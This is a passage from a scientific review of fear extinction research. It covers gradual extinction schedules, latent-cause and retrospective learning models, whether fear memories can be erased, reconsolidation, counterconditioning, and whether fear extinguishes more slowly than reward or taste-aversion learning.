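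In one experiment, Gershman and colleagues tested 47 rats for spontaneous recovery 30 days later. In another, they gave 32 rats two shocks without the tone the day after extinction and tested them for reinstatement a day later. The table shows average freezing during the last four tones of extinction and the four tones of the test.

| Group | End of extinction | 30 days later | End of extinction | After two new shocks |
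|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 24% | 28% | 13% | 54% |
| Gradual | 30% | 22% | 26% | 32% |
| Reverse | 27% | 34% | 23% | 56% |

The reinstatement result is more impressive. New shocks brought back a great deal of fear in the standard and reverse groups but little in the gradual group. The gradual and reverse groups received the same number of shocks during extinction, so getting used to shocks cannot explain the difference between them. But the gradual group was also less afraid of the chamber before the tone began, which may partly explain why it froze less during the tone.

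The differences in spontaneous recovery were statistically significant but small, and they were slow to appear. *Corrigendum* (Gershman, Jones and colleagues, 2021) removed one rat that lacked data for the 30-day test and corrected the statistics. The main result did not change, but the new analysis showed that freezing had risen the day after extinction in both groups that received shocks, though not in the standard group. An experimenter who tested only at the usual 24 hours would have concluded that gradual extinction was worse.

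Bouton's explanation for the effect of occasional pairings is that one pairing no longer signals another. This does not account for these results, because a tone without shock followed every pairing in both the gradual and the reverse schedule, yet the reverse group did not benefit as much.

### Making the shocks weaker

Experimenters can also gradually weaken the shocks. *Prediction error determines how memories are organized in the brain* reports six experiments with rats that had learned to fear a tone paired with a 0.8-milliampere shock. Over the next three days, a standard group heard the tone alone, while a gradual group received a shock with each tone, at 0.4 milliamperes on the first day, 0.2 on the second and 0.1 on the third. Both groups then heard the tone alone for at least one more day, and the researchers tested them two or three weeks later.

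Most groups had only eight rats, and in several experiments the advantage of gradual extinction was significant on one relapse test but not on another. When the researchers combined the six experiments, the 46 rats given gradual extinction showed clearly less spontaneous recovery than the 47 given standard extinction.

The order of the shocks mattered. Rats that received the same weak shocks in a scrambled order did no better than the standard group, and neither did rats that went straight from 0.8 to 0.1 milliamperes. Learning that the shock had become mild was therefore not enough to produce the advantage.

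Fading the shocks was harmful if something else also changed. Rats that learned the fear in one chamber and had gradual extinction in another later showed more spontaneous recovery than rats that had standard extinction after the same move. The same happened when three weeks passed between acquisition and extinction. In latent-cause terms, the new place or the long gap may have led the rats to infer a new cause, and they then learned that the tone was dangerous under the new cause too.

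Other experiments have given different results. Song and colleagues cite work in which switching directly to weak shocks reduced renewal and spontaneous recovery in rodents. Those animals had learned with a 0.5-milliampere shock, so the drop to 0.1 milliamperes was smaller and perhaps less surprising. Gershman and colleagues cite a study by Kehoe and White in which fading the unpleasant event did not prevent spontaneous recovery of a conditioned eyelid response in rabbits.

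### Gradual extinction in people

Shiban, Wittmann and colleagues (2015), in *Gradual extinction reduces reinstatement*, tested 31 people, using a blast of air as the unpleasant event. At the reinstatement test the next day, the gradual extinction group startled less at the dangerous cue, relative to the safe one, than the standard group. Skin conductance and expectancy ratings showed no such benefit. Shiban and colleagues report that the groups did not differ during extinction, but Wang, Luck and colleagues (2024), in *The effect of gradual extinction training*, write that the groups' startle responses already differed at the end of extinction. If so, the difference at the reinstatement test is poor evidence that gradual extinction prevented relapse.

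*Limitations of occasional reinforced extinction to alleviate spontaneous recovery and reinstatement effects* (Quintero, Flores and colleagues, 2022) reports three larger experiments, with 339 people in all. During extinction, the unpleasant event followed 9 of the 56 presentations of the cue, becoming less frequent until it stopped for the last 32. This did not reduce spontaneous recovery or reinstatement. Quintero and colleagues conclude that extinction adds new knowledge without weakening the original memory. However, they measured only what people expected, which may differ from more automatic reactions such as startle.

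Wang and colleagues used the schedules from the original rat experiments with 108 people, but could not test the theory properly. When extinction ended, participants in the gradual and reverse groups still expected more shocks after the dangerous cue than after the safe one, so the study could not measure whether an extinguished expectation returned in those groups.

The expectancy ratings suggest why. People seem to have worked out the shock schedules. In the gradual schedule, the gap between shocks grew by one trial each time, so the next shock after trial 15 would have been due on trial 21. Expectations in that group rose until trial 21 and then fell. In the reverse group, they peaked around trial 16, when the next shock would have been due on that group's schedule. A person who knows when the next shock is due does not experience the danger as slowly fading, and may need many more safe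 trials to conclude that the shocks have stopped.

Occasional shocks that follow no gradual pattern have also had mixed effects. Wang and colleagues review three experiments. In one, the shocks slowed relearning. In another, the shocks prevented the response from returning at a later test but did not affect relearning. In the third, the response never extinguished.

Gradually weakening the shocks has not worked in people either. *Fear (de)conditioning*, a conference abstract by Quintero, Morís and colleagues, reports no protection from spontaneous recovery. But the researchers waited only 20 minutes before the test, whereas the rats showed a benefit after weeks.

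### What latent-cause models explain badly

Researchers designed gradual extinction to test latent-cause theory, but the original model could not explain the results. In the model, each cause has a fixed shock probability, which the learner estimates from the proportion of trials with shocks. The gradual and reverse groups received equal numbers of shocks, so the model predicts the same fear in both.

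Song and colleagues solved this by adding four assumptions:

- The learner considers recently active causes more likely, and this preference fades with time.
- Within each cause, the learner updates its expectations with the Rescorla-Wagner rule, which gives recent trials more weight.
- Between sessions, the learner settles on the most probable explanation of the past and forgets its doubts.
- The animal has a tendency to repeat what it did on the previous trial, whatever it now expects.

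When Song and colleagues removed any one of these assumptions, the model no longer reproduced the pattern. This doesn't show that rats reason this way, because the researchers chose the assumptions and tuned the model's numbers to fit these same experiments.

Even the improved model predicts only the order of the groups correctly. In the gradual group, simulated fear was lower at the later tests than at the end of extinction, while the rats' fear changed little. In the reverse group, simulated fear stayed about the same, while the rats' fear rose. The model also predicts that fear will keep falling the day after extinction, but it rose in both groups that had received shocks.

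Experiments on the timing of extinction partly support the model. In one, nine tones spread over three sessions led to less relapse than nine in one session. Song and colleagues reproduced this in simulation, but only after making the simulated animals less inclined to infer new causes. In another experiment they cite, extinction within an hour of acquisition led to little relapse, while extinction one or three days later led to a lot. This fits the model well, since a short gap makes it likely that the same cause is still active. But Lebrón and colleagues saw fear recover overnight after early extinction, and Chang and colleagues advise waiting a day, so the evidence on early extinction conflicts.

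Rescorla also found that gradual extinction was less effective than standard extinction against reinstatement. Song and colleagues suggest that the reminder shocks, at 0.5 milliamperes, were too weak for the rats to find unpleasant, and simulated them as no shock. That seems doubtful, because in Ader and colleagues' experiment a single one-second shock of that strength kept most rats out of a dark box for several minutes.

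Latent-cause models also differ in which findings they can explain. Cochran and Cisler compared several in simulations. A 2007 model by Redish and colleagues reproduced slower extinction after partial reinforcement but not blocking, while Gershman's 2017 model did the opposite. Neither reproduced backward blocking, in which an animal learns about two cues together, then about one of them alone, and therefore responds less to the absent one. Cochran and Cisler's own model reproduced all three. But it wrongly predicts that fading the shocks should still help after a change of place or a delay, because in the model neither by itself prompts the learner to infer a new cause. The other models might also have done better with different settings.

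### Relapse without hidden causes

Some models explain relapse without assuming that the animal infers hidden causes. In *ConFER* (2024), a model based on brain circuits, the link between the place and the extinction memory weakens with time. The link between the place and the shock also weakens, but this has little effect, so fear returns. The model closely matches the gradual recovery that Quirk measured in rats in 2002. Spontaneous recovery alone is therefore not enough evidence that animals infer hidden causes.

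Jeong, Zsembik and colleagues (2026), in *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning*, present a more direct challenge. In their theory, an animal does not store how often the outcome follows the cue. It stores how often the cue came before the outcome, and works out the rest:

P(outcome after cue) = P(cue before outcome) × P(outcome) / P(cue)

The two probabilities can differ greatly. If a cue precedes every reward but only one cue in ten is followed by a reward, the backward probability is 100% and the forward probability is 10%. The animal can update the backward probability only when an outcome occurs. Ordinary extinction includes no outcomes, so the stored memory doesn't change. The animal stops responding because the overall rate of outcomes has fallen to zero. On this view, gradual extinction may reduce relapse by teaching the animal that shocks are rare, without weakening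 what it learned about the tone.

The theory predicts that animals unlearn a cue when they receive the outcome without it. Jeong and colleagues taught mice that each of two tones, A and B, brought sugar water half the time. Mice that then heard only tone A, without reward, later relearned it within a few trials. When rewarded B trials were mixed into the extinction of A, mice relearned A about as slowly as they had first learned it, and 40% never relearned it.

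The latent-cause model by Redish and colleagues can explain this, because the rewarded trials make extinction resemble acquisition. Jeong and colleagues therefore gave mice five daily sessions of A without reward before any sessions with rewarded B trials. According to latent-cause models, the mice should have attributed the omissions to a new cause during the first five days, which would protect the memory of A, and later rewards after a different tone should not change that. Yet the mice relearned A more slowly than B.

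This is strong evidence against the latent-cause models that Jeong and colleagues tested, but it comes from learning about sugar water. In a simpler experiment with shocks, they found that mice that received shocks without the cue during extinction regained their fear of the cue more slowly. But slow relearning is weak evidence of erasure, because Bouton and Swartzentruber found it in rats that still had the original memory.

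The theory must also explain reinstatement, in which shocks without the cue bring fear back. It can if a few shocks are enough to raise the animal's estimate of how often shocks occur, but weakening the backward association takes many. Experimenters could test this by varying the number of shocks given after extinction. A few should revive the fear, while a long series should make the fear harder to relearn.

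## Can a fear memory ever be erased?

Nobody has shown conclusively that training can erase an established fear from a normal adult brain. Some treatments nearly eliminate relapse, and extinction can undo some of the changes that fear learning makes at synapses. Researchers often call such results erasure, but most of these results would look the same if the memory had survived and become harder to retrieve.

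### What would count as erasure?

Complete erasure would leave an animal as if it had never learned the fear. It would not relapse on any test, it would relearn the fear no faster than it did the first time, and its brain would contain no physical trace of the learning.

Showing that an animal falls short of this standard is much easier than showing that it meets it. One clear relapse proves that some of the memory survived, but a study may find no relapse only because the experimenter chose the wrong reminder, tested too few animals or measured the wrong response. Slow relearning is also weak evidence of erasure. Researchers can examine certain synapses in one region, but not every place where the brain might store part of a memory.

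Young rats can stop showing a learned fear while the memory remains. *From Resilience to Vulnerability* (Callaghan, Graham and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in which rats aged 16 and 23 days received two pairings of white noise with a shock. Both groups were equally afraid straight afterwards, but two days later the younger rats had lost most of their fear. Many experiments have found that a reminder before the test, or a drug that reduces inhibition in the brain, can bring such forgotten fears back. The younger rats still had the memory, but the noise alone did not retrieve it.

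### Extinction in infant rats

Fear memories in infant rats are among the best candidates for erasure through ordinary extinction. In the experiments that Callaghan and colleagues review, 17-day-old rats showed no renewal, reinstatement or spontaneous recovery after extinction, whereas older rats relapsed. A drug that blocks NMDA receptors stopped the infants from acquiring fear. It did not impair their extinction, but it did impair extinction in 24-day-old rats. Switching off the prefrontal cortex before extinction impaired later recall of the extinction only in the older rats.

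Kim and Richardson looked for evidence that did not depend on a failure to relapse. According to the Society for Neuroscience's *Very Young Found to Process Fear Memories in Unique Way* (2008), they trained rats aged 16 and 23 days to associate a sound with a mild shock, and used an anaesthetic to switch off the amygdala temporarily. Rats of both ages needed the amygdala to extinguish the fear the first time. After retraining, the older rats could extinguish the fear again without the amygdala, presumably because they could use the extinction memory they already had. The younger rats still needed the amygdala, as if they had never been through extinction. This suggests that the younger rats had not stored a separate extinction memory, as one would expect if extinction had weakened the fear memory itself.

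Other laboratories have since found relapse in infants. *Reinstatement of an extinguished fear conditioned response in infant rats*, by Revillo, Trebucq and colleagues (2015), reports relapse in 17-day-old rats, the same age as those that had failed to relapse. *A sensory-enhanced context allows renewal of an extinguished fear response* (2013) reports renewal in infants when the two chambers differed in more ways, including smell. Adult rats can also fail to show renewal if the chambers are too alike, so some of the earlier infants may not have noticed that they had moved.

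Early experience also affects whether fear returns after extinction. Callaghan and colleagues describe infant rats that experimenters separated from their mothers for three hours a day between the ages of 2 and 14 days. At 17 days old, these rats showed both renewal and reinstatement after extinction. They also remembered a fear for up to 30 days, while rats raised normally forgot it in as little as 10. A 17-day-old brain can therefore store fear in a form that survives extinction. Infants seem to relapse less readily than adults, but we can no longer safely say that extinction erases their fears.

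### The nets around nerve cells

As the brain matures, a mesh of proteins and sugars called a perineuronal net forms around some nerve cells. Gogolla and colleagues, in *Perineuronal Nets Protect Fear Memories from Erasure* (2009), found that these nets appear in the amygdala at about the age when extinguished fears begin to return. In their experiments, as Yong describes them in *The guardians of fear* (2009), mice that learned to fear white noise before they were 16 days old did not regain the fear after extinction, even when the shocks resumed. In mice trained after 23 days of age, the fear came back quickly.

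Gogolla and colleagues then injected the amygdala of three-month-old mice with an enzyme that dissolves the nets. These adults learned the fear normally, but after extinction it did not return. According to *Perineuronal Nets in the CNS*, the enzyme had no such effect if the mice received it after learning the fear, even if extinction had not yet begun. The treatment therefore cannot erase an ordinary adult fear memory. It seems to make the brain store the next fear in a form that is easier to erase. Yong reports that the enzyme also greatly weakened long-term potentiation, so the treated mice may have formed a weaker memory that looked normal at first.

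In *Selective Disruption of Perineuronal Nets in Mice Lacking Crtl1*, Poli, Viglione and colleagues (2023) studied adult mice with nets weakened by the genetic removal of a protein that helps to assemble them. Ten of these mice and ten normal mice learned to fear a tone equally well and then had two days of extinction. Both groups froze similarly little by the end of extinction, but the mice with weakened nets froze less in tests of spontaneous recovery and renewal 7 and 42 days later. Mice with weakened nets that had no extinction still froze normally nine days after acquisition, so ordinary forgetting does not explain the difference.

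However, more effective extinction might explain it. The mice with weakened nets lost most of their fear on the first day of extinction, a day earlier than the normal mice, so they heard many more tones after their fear had gone. This may have strengthened their extinction memory. Poli and colleagues also found that the tone no longer activated the amygdala in these mice at the end of the first day, and took this as a sign of erasure. But the mice had stopped freezing by then, so the amygdala could have been inactive because they weren't afraid at that moment.

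### Very early and very long extinction

Since a new memory takes hours to stabilise, extinction that starts soon enough might prevent it from becoming permanent. Myers and colleagues tested this in rats, using startle to measure fear (described in Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *Advances in fear memory erasure and its neural mechanisms*). Extinction began 10 minutes, 1 hour or 72 hours after acquisition. Rats whose extinction began within an hour showed almost no spontaneous recovery, renewal or reinstatement.

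Guo and colleagues write that several laboratories have repeated this result. But when Lebrón and colleagues also began extinction after an hour, their rats' fear returned overnight. Another group looked for evidence of the original memory other than relapse, and found that the memory had survived immediate extinction. Starting early may sometimes reduce relapse, but it does not reliably erase the fear.

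Another possibility is to continue extinction for far longer than usual. Denniston, Chang and Miller (2003) gave rats either 160 or 800 presentations of a feared cue without shock, and found less renewal after 800. *The Role of the Entorhinal Cortex in Extinction* describes a similar effect in rats that had learned to avoid a place where they received a shock. Spontaneous recovery was not readily seen when the rats spent longer there without being shocked. Renewal would decrease whether the hundreds of extra trials wore away the original memory or built an extinction memory strong enough to carry over to new places.

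### Weakening the synapses again

Researchers can also look for erasure directly, at the synapses that fear learning strengthens in the lateral nucleus of the amygdala. In *Amount of fear extinction changes its underlying mechanisms*, researchers used slices of rat brain. They stimulated fibres from the thalamus, which relays sound to the amygdala, and recorded the current in the receiving cells. A larger current means a stronger connection.

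| Training before the measurement | Response (picoamperes per microampere of stimulation) |
|---|---|
| None | 5.28 |
| Acquisition only | 8.79 |
| Acquisition and one extinction session | 6.71 |
| Acquisition and two extinction sessions | 5.63 |
| Acquisition and three extinction sessions | 4.68 |

After a single session, the connection was no longer significantly stronger than in untrained rats. It seemed to weaken further with each session, but the differences between the extinction groups were not significant.

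When the researchers destroyed many of the intercalated cells after one extinction session, the rats recalled extinction poorly. After three sessions, the same damage made no difference. The researchers conclude that inhibition suppresses the fear at first and that erasure in the amygdala takes over later.

They accept that this does not erase the whole memory, because other experiments have found relapse after several extinction sessions. Part of the memory may survive outside the amygdala, or the weakened synapses may regain their strength.

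Nabavi and colleagues tested whether weakening these synapses is enough to remove fear. According to *Memory Trace for Fear Extinction* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2023), Nabavi's team used light to stimulate the fibres that carry sound signals to the amygdala, and the animals learned to fear this stimulation. A pattern of light that weakens synapses then removed the fear, and a pattern that strengthens them brought it back without another shock. The memory may have been dormant, or the light may have rebuilt the connection. In either case, the strength of these synapses controlled whether the animals were afraid.

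After ordinary extinction, however, the strengthening pattern did not restore the fear, though it should have if extinction had only weakened those synapses. Liu and colleagues also cite an experiment in which the synapses for a feared cue remained strong after extinction. In another, researchers labelled the points of contact between cells that had been active during fear learning. These grew after acquisition, shrank after extinction and grew again when the animals relearned the fear. The answer may therefore depend on which synapses the experimenter measures.

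Evidence also suggests that some synapses must weaken for extinction to occur. A synapse becomes weaker when the receiving cell removes glutamate receptors from its surface. According to *The Basolateral Amygdala*, a substance that blocks this removal prevented extinction when animals received it during training.

### Reopening an old memory

Reconsolidation suggests a way to change a fear memory long after it has formed. Researchers think that it works in four steps:

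1. A reminder, such as one tone without a shock, makes the animal retrieve the memory.
2. The memory becomes unstable, partly because cells break down proteins at the synapses that store it.
3. For a limited time, about six hours in rats, drugs or new experiences can alter the memory.
4. Cells make new proteins, which stabilise the memory again.

Nader, Schafe and LeDoux tested this in 2000. They taught rats to fear a tone, played it once the next day as a reminder, and immediately infused the amygdala with a drug that blocks protein production. A day later, the rats froze much less than untreated rats. The drug had no such effect without the reminder, or when infused six hours after it. It also worked when the memory was two weeks old, long after the original consolidation should have ended.

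Later work supports the idea that a memory must become unstable before such a drug can damage it. Guo and colleagues cite an experiment by Suzuki and colleagues in which blocking certain calcium channels or cannabinoid receptors protected a recalled memory from such a drug. But researchers infer amnesia from a lack of fear after the drug, which could also mean that the rats were unable to retrieve the memory.

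Monfils and colleagues (2009) used extinction instead of the drug. They played a feared tone once to rats as a reminder, then waited before starting a normal extinction session. Rats that began extinction 10 minutes or an hour after the reminder showed no spontaneous recovery, renewal or reinstatement. But fear returned in rats that waited six hours, by which time the memory should have stabilised. Monfils and colleagues argued that extinction soon after the reminder had rewritten the fear memory as safe.

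An experiment with adolescent rats challenges this explanation. *Memory retrieval before or after extinction reduces recovery of fear* describes rats that heard one noise without shock as a reminder, spent ten minutes in their home cage and then heard 30 more. As expected, they showed less renewal than rats without the separate reminder. But a reminder given after extinction also reduced the return of fear. That reminder came too late to make the memory unstable before extinction could rewrite it, so separating one trial from the rest may help for some other reason.

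### Do reminders work in people?

Schiller and colleagues (2010) adapted the method for people, using coloured squares and mild shocks to the wrist. Fear returned the next day in people who had extinction training without a reminder or six hours after a reminder, but not in people who had it ten minutes after a reminder. The difference was still present about a year later.

Some other experiments had similar results. In *Updating Fearful Memories with Extinction Training during Reconsolidation*, 17 people learned to fear two cues and were reminded of only one before extinction training on both. After a reinstatement procedure, their skin conductance rose more in response to the cue they had not been reminded of. The design is strong because each person serves as their own control.

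Björkstrand, Agren and colleagues (2015), in *Disruption of Memory Reconsolidation Erases a Fear Memory Trace*, followed up for 18 months on people who had received a reminder, then extinction either 10 minutes or 6 hours later. When the researchers paired the cue with shock four more times, the 6-hour group responded more strongly to that cue than to the safe one, while the 10-minute group showed no significant difference. Amygdala activity from the original experiment predicted the return of fear only in the 6-hour group.

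The title of that paper overstates the evidence. The two groups had only ten and nine people, and the difference between them just reached significance (p = 0.05) on a test that looked for an effect in one direction. An ordinary two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.10. Björkstrand and colleagues also did not compare each person's relearning with their first learning, the comparison that matters for erasure.

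Chalkia and colleagues (2020) repeated Schiller and colleagues' experiment as a registered replication, in which a journal reviews the methods and analysis plan before the researchers collect any data. The reminder did not stop the fear from returning. Chalkia and colleagues also reanalysed the original data and found that the benefit depended on which participants the analysis left out. Excluding people who never learned the fear is reasonable, since they have no fear memory to change, but different exclusion rules can produce different results.

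*Investigating the efficacy of the reminder-extinction procedure to disrupt contextual threat memories* also found no benefit from a reminder. In virtual reality, 40 people learned to fear a place, and their startle responses recovered equally with and without a reminder before extinction. This was a less direct test of the original claim, because the earlier human experiments used cues rather than places.

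Supporters of reconsolidation have proposed several conditions that might explain the conflict. A reminder may have to contain something unexpected, because otherwise the animal has nothing to update. Strong or old memories may also resist change. Guo and colleagues describe work by Gräff and colleagues in which a reminder followed by extinction prevented the return of a one-day-old fear in mice, but not of a 30-day-old fear. *A novelty-retrieval-extinction paradigm leads to persistent attenuation of remote fear memories* reports that mice with a month-old fear showed no relapse on any of the three standard tests when they had explored an unfamiliar space for five minutes, two hours before the reminder and extinction.

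These conditions are plausible, but they make the theory hard to test in people. No behavioural sign shows whether a reminder has made someone's memory unstable, so if the treatment fails, a supporter can always say that the memory stayed stable. For now, the drug experiments in rodents are good evidence that recalled memories can become unstable, but the evidence that a reminder helps extinction erase human fears is weak.

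### Pairing the cue with reward

Counterconditioning replaces the shock with something pleasant, whereas ordinary extinction only omits it. *Unravelling the neurocognitive mechanisms underlying counterconditioning in humans* (Wirz, Houtekamer and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods in two groups of 24 people. Participants saw pictures of animals and objects, and half the pictures in one category came with a shock. One group then had ordinary extinction. The other could earn €0.50 by pressing a button quickly when a picture from the category paired with shocks appeared, and succeeded about 70% of the time.

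The next day, neither group received shocks or rewards. The extinction group's pupils again widened more for the dangerous category than for the safe one, a sign that fear had returned. The counterconditioning group's pupils showed no significant difference. The extinction group also rated the dangerous category as less pleasant, while the counterconditioning group rated the two about equally.

The pupil result comes from only 15 people in each group, and several of the comparisons were significant only on one-sided tests. Skin conductance did not show the same benefit. Pupils also widen when people expect a reward, so part of the change in the counterconditioning group may have come from knowing they could no longer win money. Wirz and colleagues tested for reinstatement, but new shocks did not revive fear in either group, so that test could not show which treatment was better.

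Counterconditioning did not erase the memory of the experience. In a surprise memory test, the counterconditioning group recognised pictures from the dangerous category better than pictures from the safe one, including those they had seen during the original shocks. The extinction group showed no such advantage. Brain scans suggested that the two treatments work differently. Counterconditioning increased activity in the nucleus accumbens, a region involved in reward, and reduced it in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, which became more active during extinction.

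The most likely explanation is that reward creates a competing memory that is easier to retrieve than the memory of "no shock". The fear can still return, as it did after 28 days in rats that Bouton and Peck had trained to associate a feared tone with food. Wirz and colleagues began counterconditioning within minutes of acquisition and tested people after one day, so their experiment provides little evidence about treating an old fear over the long term.

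### Inhibition, erasure or both?

Barad answered the title question of *Is extinction of fear erasure or inhibition?* in its subtitle, "Why both, of course". Quirk (2006), summarising a review by Barad and colleagues, described chemical changes in the amygdala that may strengthen inhibition during extinction and added that extinction might also erase some of the conditioning. Liu and colleagues similarly suggest that some synapses weaken during extinction while others store new learning that suppresses the fear.

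Many researchers still explain extinction mainly as new learning. *Age-specific sex effects in extinction of conditioned fear in rodents*, a recent review, describes extinction as generally a new memory that interferes with the old one. It cites relapse as evidence, but relapse is also compatible with partial erasure. The idea that extinction leaves the fear memory untouched is hard to reconcile with the evidence from synapses, especially the finding that extinction fails when synapses cannot weaken.

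Partial erasure does not easily explain why fear can return almost at full strength. Herry and colleagues found that the tone easily excited the fear neurons during renewal, which should not have happened if extinction had returned all the relevant synapses to their original state. Probably either some of the strengthened synapses survive, or signals about the place make up for the ones that have weakened. Barad's answer therefore fits the evidence better than pure new learning does, as long as "erasure" means losing some connections and not the whole fear memory.

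## Is fear harder to extinguish than other learning?

Nobody has shown that fear in general is harder to extinguish than other learning. Responses learned with food also return after extinction. In the best-matched experiments with people, reactions to cues for pain and for pain relief faded at about the same rate, though there are hints that a cue for pain stays slightly unpleasant after extinction. Much of fear's apparent persistence may come from how experimenters train it and from how much an animal can lose by ignoring a real danger.

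### Relapse after learning about food

Pavlov discovered spontaneous recovery in dogs that had learned to expect food, and rats show renewal with cues for sugar and alcohol. Reinstatement also occurs outside fear. Michaud (2023), in *An Exploration Of Reinstatement After Extinction Of A Conditioned Taste Aversion*, describes a 1958 experiment in which rats stopped pressing a lever that no longer produced food, then began again after a few free pellets. In a later experiment, rats learned two responses, each with its own reward. After both responses were extinguished, a free delivery of one reward revived the response that had earned it. Anselme and Güntürkün cite evidence that rats that had learned to work for cocaine resumed after a single injection.

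Relapse is therefore not unique to fear. Fear might still relapse more strongly than a comparable memory of food, or take longer to extinguish. To test this, experimenters need a fear memory and a food memory that are otherwise alike, and these are hard to create.

### Why a fair comparison is difficult

Cassaday, Muir and colleagues (2023) point out in *From safety to frustration* that rats need more pairings to learn about food than about shock, because food is a less striking event. If an experimenter gives a food group and a shock group the same number of pairings, the food group will have learned less when extinction begins. If the food group instead trains until its response is as strong as the shock group's, it will have had more practice over a longer period, which may help the memory consolidate. Food and shock experiments also tend to use different cue lengths and gaps between trials.

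The responses also differ, since rats freeze at a cue for shock but poke their noses into the food tray at a cue for food. If freezing falls from 80% of the tone to 40%, and nose-pokes fall from ten to five, both have halved, but the rats' expectations of shock and food may not have changed equally. Hunger also affects nose-poking, because a rat that has eaten enough will ignore the tray even if it remembers that the cue predicts food.

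Testing both kinds of cue in the same people, with the same measures, removes some of these problems. Andreatta and Pauli (2015), in *Appetitive vs. Aversive conditioning in humans*, studied 33 people who had not eaten breakfast. One shape on a screen came before a painful shock 16 times, another before a piece of chocolate or a small pretzel 16 times, and a third before neither. Each shape then appeared eight times without shock or food.

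During acquisition, a burst of noise startled people more during the shock cue than during the neutral shape, and less during the food cue. Skin conductance rose for both the shock and food cues. During extinction, neither measure showed a significant difference between the shapes. Only the pleasantness ratings suggested an asymmetry between fear and food learning. After extinction, participants still found the shock cue less pleasant than the neutral shape, but no longer found the food cue significantly more pleasant.

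Andreatta and Pauli conclude that the response to the food cue extinguished faster. This is weak evidence. The p-values for the two comparisons were 0.023 and 0.086, and the fact that only one is below the usual threshold of 0.05 does not show that the two cues differed in how much learning remained. The events were also unequal, since the shock lasted a fifth of a second while participants ate the food at their own pace. A technical fault prevented the researchers from reporting how pleasant participants found the food. During acquisition, each shape appeared with a symbol of its outcome, such as a lightning bolt. These symbols were absent during extinction, so participants could tell at once that something had changed.

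Two later experiments compared pain with relief from pain, so that both outcomes involved the same sense. In *Acquisition learning is stronger for aversive than appetitive events*, van der Schaaf, Schmidt and colleagues (2022) treated the forearms of 36 people with capsaicin, which makes chillies hot, and warmed the skin to produce a steady pain of about 40 on a 100-point scale. One shape signalled a rise to about 80, another a fall to about 0, and a third no change. People's ratings of the pain cue changed more during acquisition than their ratings of the relief cue, but the two changed at similar rates during extinction. At the end, people still rated the pain cue as more unpleasant, relative to the no-change cue, than they had at the start, while their ratings of the relief cue had returned to their starting level.

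Li, Busch and colleagues (2026), in *Shared and distinct neural pathways of aversive and appetitive pain-related learning*, used the same method with 68 people. They had predicted slower extinction for the pain cue than for the relief cue, but found no difference. Their main analysis showed no difference in acquisition either, though exploratory analyses suggested that people began to dislike the pain cue sooner than they began to like the relief cue.

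Li and colleagues also report that ratings of the relief cue returned to their starting point, but ratings of the pain cue did not. However, ratings of the no-change cue had also changed. The table shows the change in each rating from the start of the experiment to the end of extinction, on a 100-point scale where positive numbers mean more unpleasant.

| Cue | Change since the start | Change relative to the no-change cue |
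|---|---|---|
| Pain | +13.5 | +6.3 |
| No change | +7.3 | 0 |
| Relief | −1.1 | −8.4 |

The relief cue was still more pleasant than the no-change cue, by about as much as the pain cue was more unpleasant, so by this comparison extinction was incomplete for both. The 2022 experiment provides better evidence of a lingering dislike because it accounted for drift in the no-change cue, but that evidence came from an exploratory analysis of a small group.

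All three experiments stopped at the end of extinction, so they cannot show whether fear relapses more than learning about food or relief.

### Taste aversion

Taste aversion is a useful test case because animals can learn it from one bout of illness, without any shock, and it has a reputation for lasting decades. *Another Example of Conditioned Taste Aversion*, a review of research on snails, describes an objection to treating this persistence as resistance to extinction. An animal that refuses to taste a food never finds out that the food has become safe. When experimenters make animals drink the flavoured water, the aversion extinguishes at almost the same rate as other learned responses.

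Even one extinction trial can have an effect, although it takes time to appear. Berman, Hazvi and colleagues (2003) found in *Conflicting processes in the extinction of conditioned taste aversion* that extinction became apparent only 90 minutes after the trial, so testing the animals straight away would have missed it.

An earlier study, *Memory extinction, learning anew, and learning the new* (Berman and Dudai, 2001), suggests that extinction of a taste aversion involves new learning. It examined the insular cortex, which rats need to remember taste aversions. Forming a lasting aversion to an unfamiliar taste required new proteins in that region, the enzyme MAP kinase, and two kinds of receptor, one for noradrenaline and one for acetylcholine. Of these, extinction required only new proteins and the noradrenaline receptors. The requirements may differ because the taste is no longer unfamiliar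 during extinction. Fear extinction may differ from taste extinction in needing MAP kinase, since blocking the enzyme in the amygdala prevented fear from falling, but the two experiments studied different parts of the brain.

Extinguished taste aversions return after a delay or a change of place, as fear does. Reinstatement, the return of an extinguished aversion after a new bout of illness, is much harder to produce. Bouton failed to find it in 1982, and Schachtman, Brown and Miller reported it in 1985. Michaud, working in Bouton's laboratory, then ran six experiments with rats. A close repetition of the 1985 method produced no reinstatement. Making the rats ill in an unfamiliar place produced a very small effect, and neither more training nor a shorter wait before the test helped. Reinstatement appeared clearly only in the last experiment, in which the rats had two pairings of taste and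 illness a day, five hours apart, and were also tested five hours after the new bout of illness.

Michaud proposes that a bout of illness revives the aversion only if it signals that another pairing is coming soon. In fear experiments, shocks usually come minutes apart, so one shock is a good sign that another will follow. Taste experiments often use only one pairing a day. If Michaud is right, the difference comes from the spacing of trials, not from any special property of fear or taste. One success after several failures is not much evidence. But reinstatement also seems to be absent when rabbits learn to close their third eyelid at a signal for an unpleasant event, so learning about something harmful evidently does not guarantee reinstatement.

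### Fast learning and slow extinction

Taste aversion is learned very fast but extinguishes at a fairly ordinary speed. Ants also learn fast, but what they learn can resist extinction. Piqueret, Sandoz and d'Ettorre (2019), in *Ants learn fast and do not forget*, taught foragers of the species *Formica fusca* that an odour marked a drop of sugar solution. One trial created a preference for the odour that lasted three days. To test extinction, the researchers put ants back in the arena for two minutes at a time with the odour but no sugar. Ants that had received six training trials still preferred the odour just as much after six of these visits.

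Despite the title, other ants had lost their preference when the researchers first tested them a week after training. A memory can resist contrary experience and still fade with time. These ants had learned about a reward, so fear is not the only learning that can be both fast and hard to extinguish. But reward learning is not always so persistent. In *Memory extinction and spontaneous recovery shaping parasitoid foraging behavior*, wasps that lay their eggs in other insects lost a learned preference for the smell of black mustard, at least temporarily, after finding only traces of their hosts on the plant.

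Extinction can be slower when food or shock follows a cue only some of the time during training, which is called the partial reinforcement effect. The Rescorla-Wagner rule predicts the opposite, because a cue paired with shock half the time has a strength of around 0.5 instead of nearly 1, and so should extinguish sooner.

In latent-cause models, the effect occurs because animals have difficulty noticing that extinction has begun. Anselme and Güntürkün discuss two other explanations. Animals may learn to tolerate trials without reward, or they may pay less attention to their surroundings when extinction begins, which leaves the cue less ambiguous. Bouton and Michaud found the effect in taste aversion in 2022, so it too extends beyond shock and food. Because of this effect, a comparison that paired shock with every cue but food with only half could make food learning look more persistent than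 fear, and swapping the schedules could make fear look more persistent.

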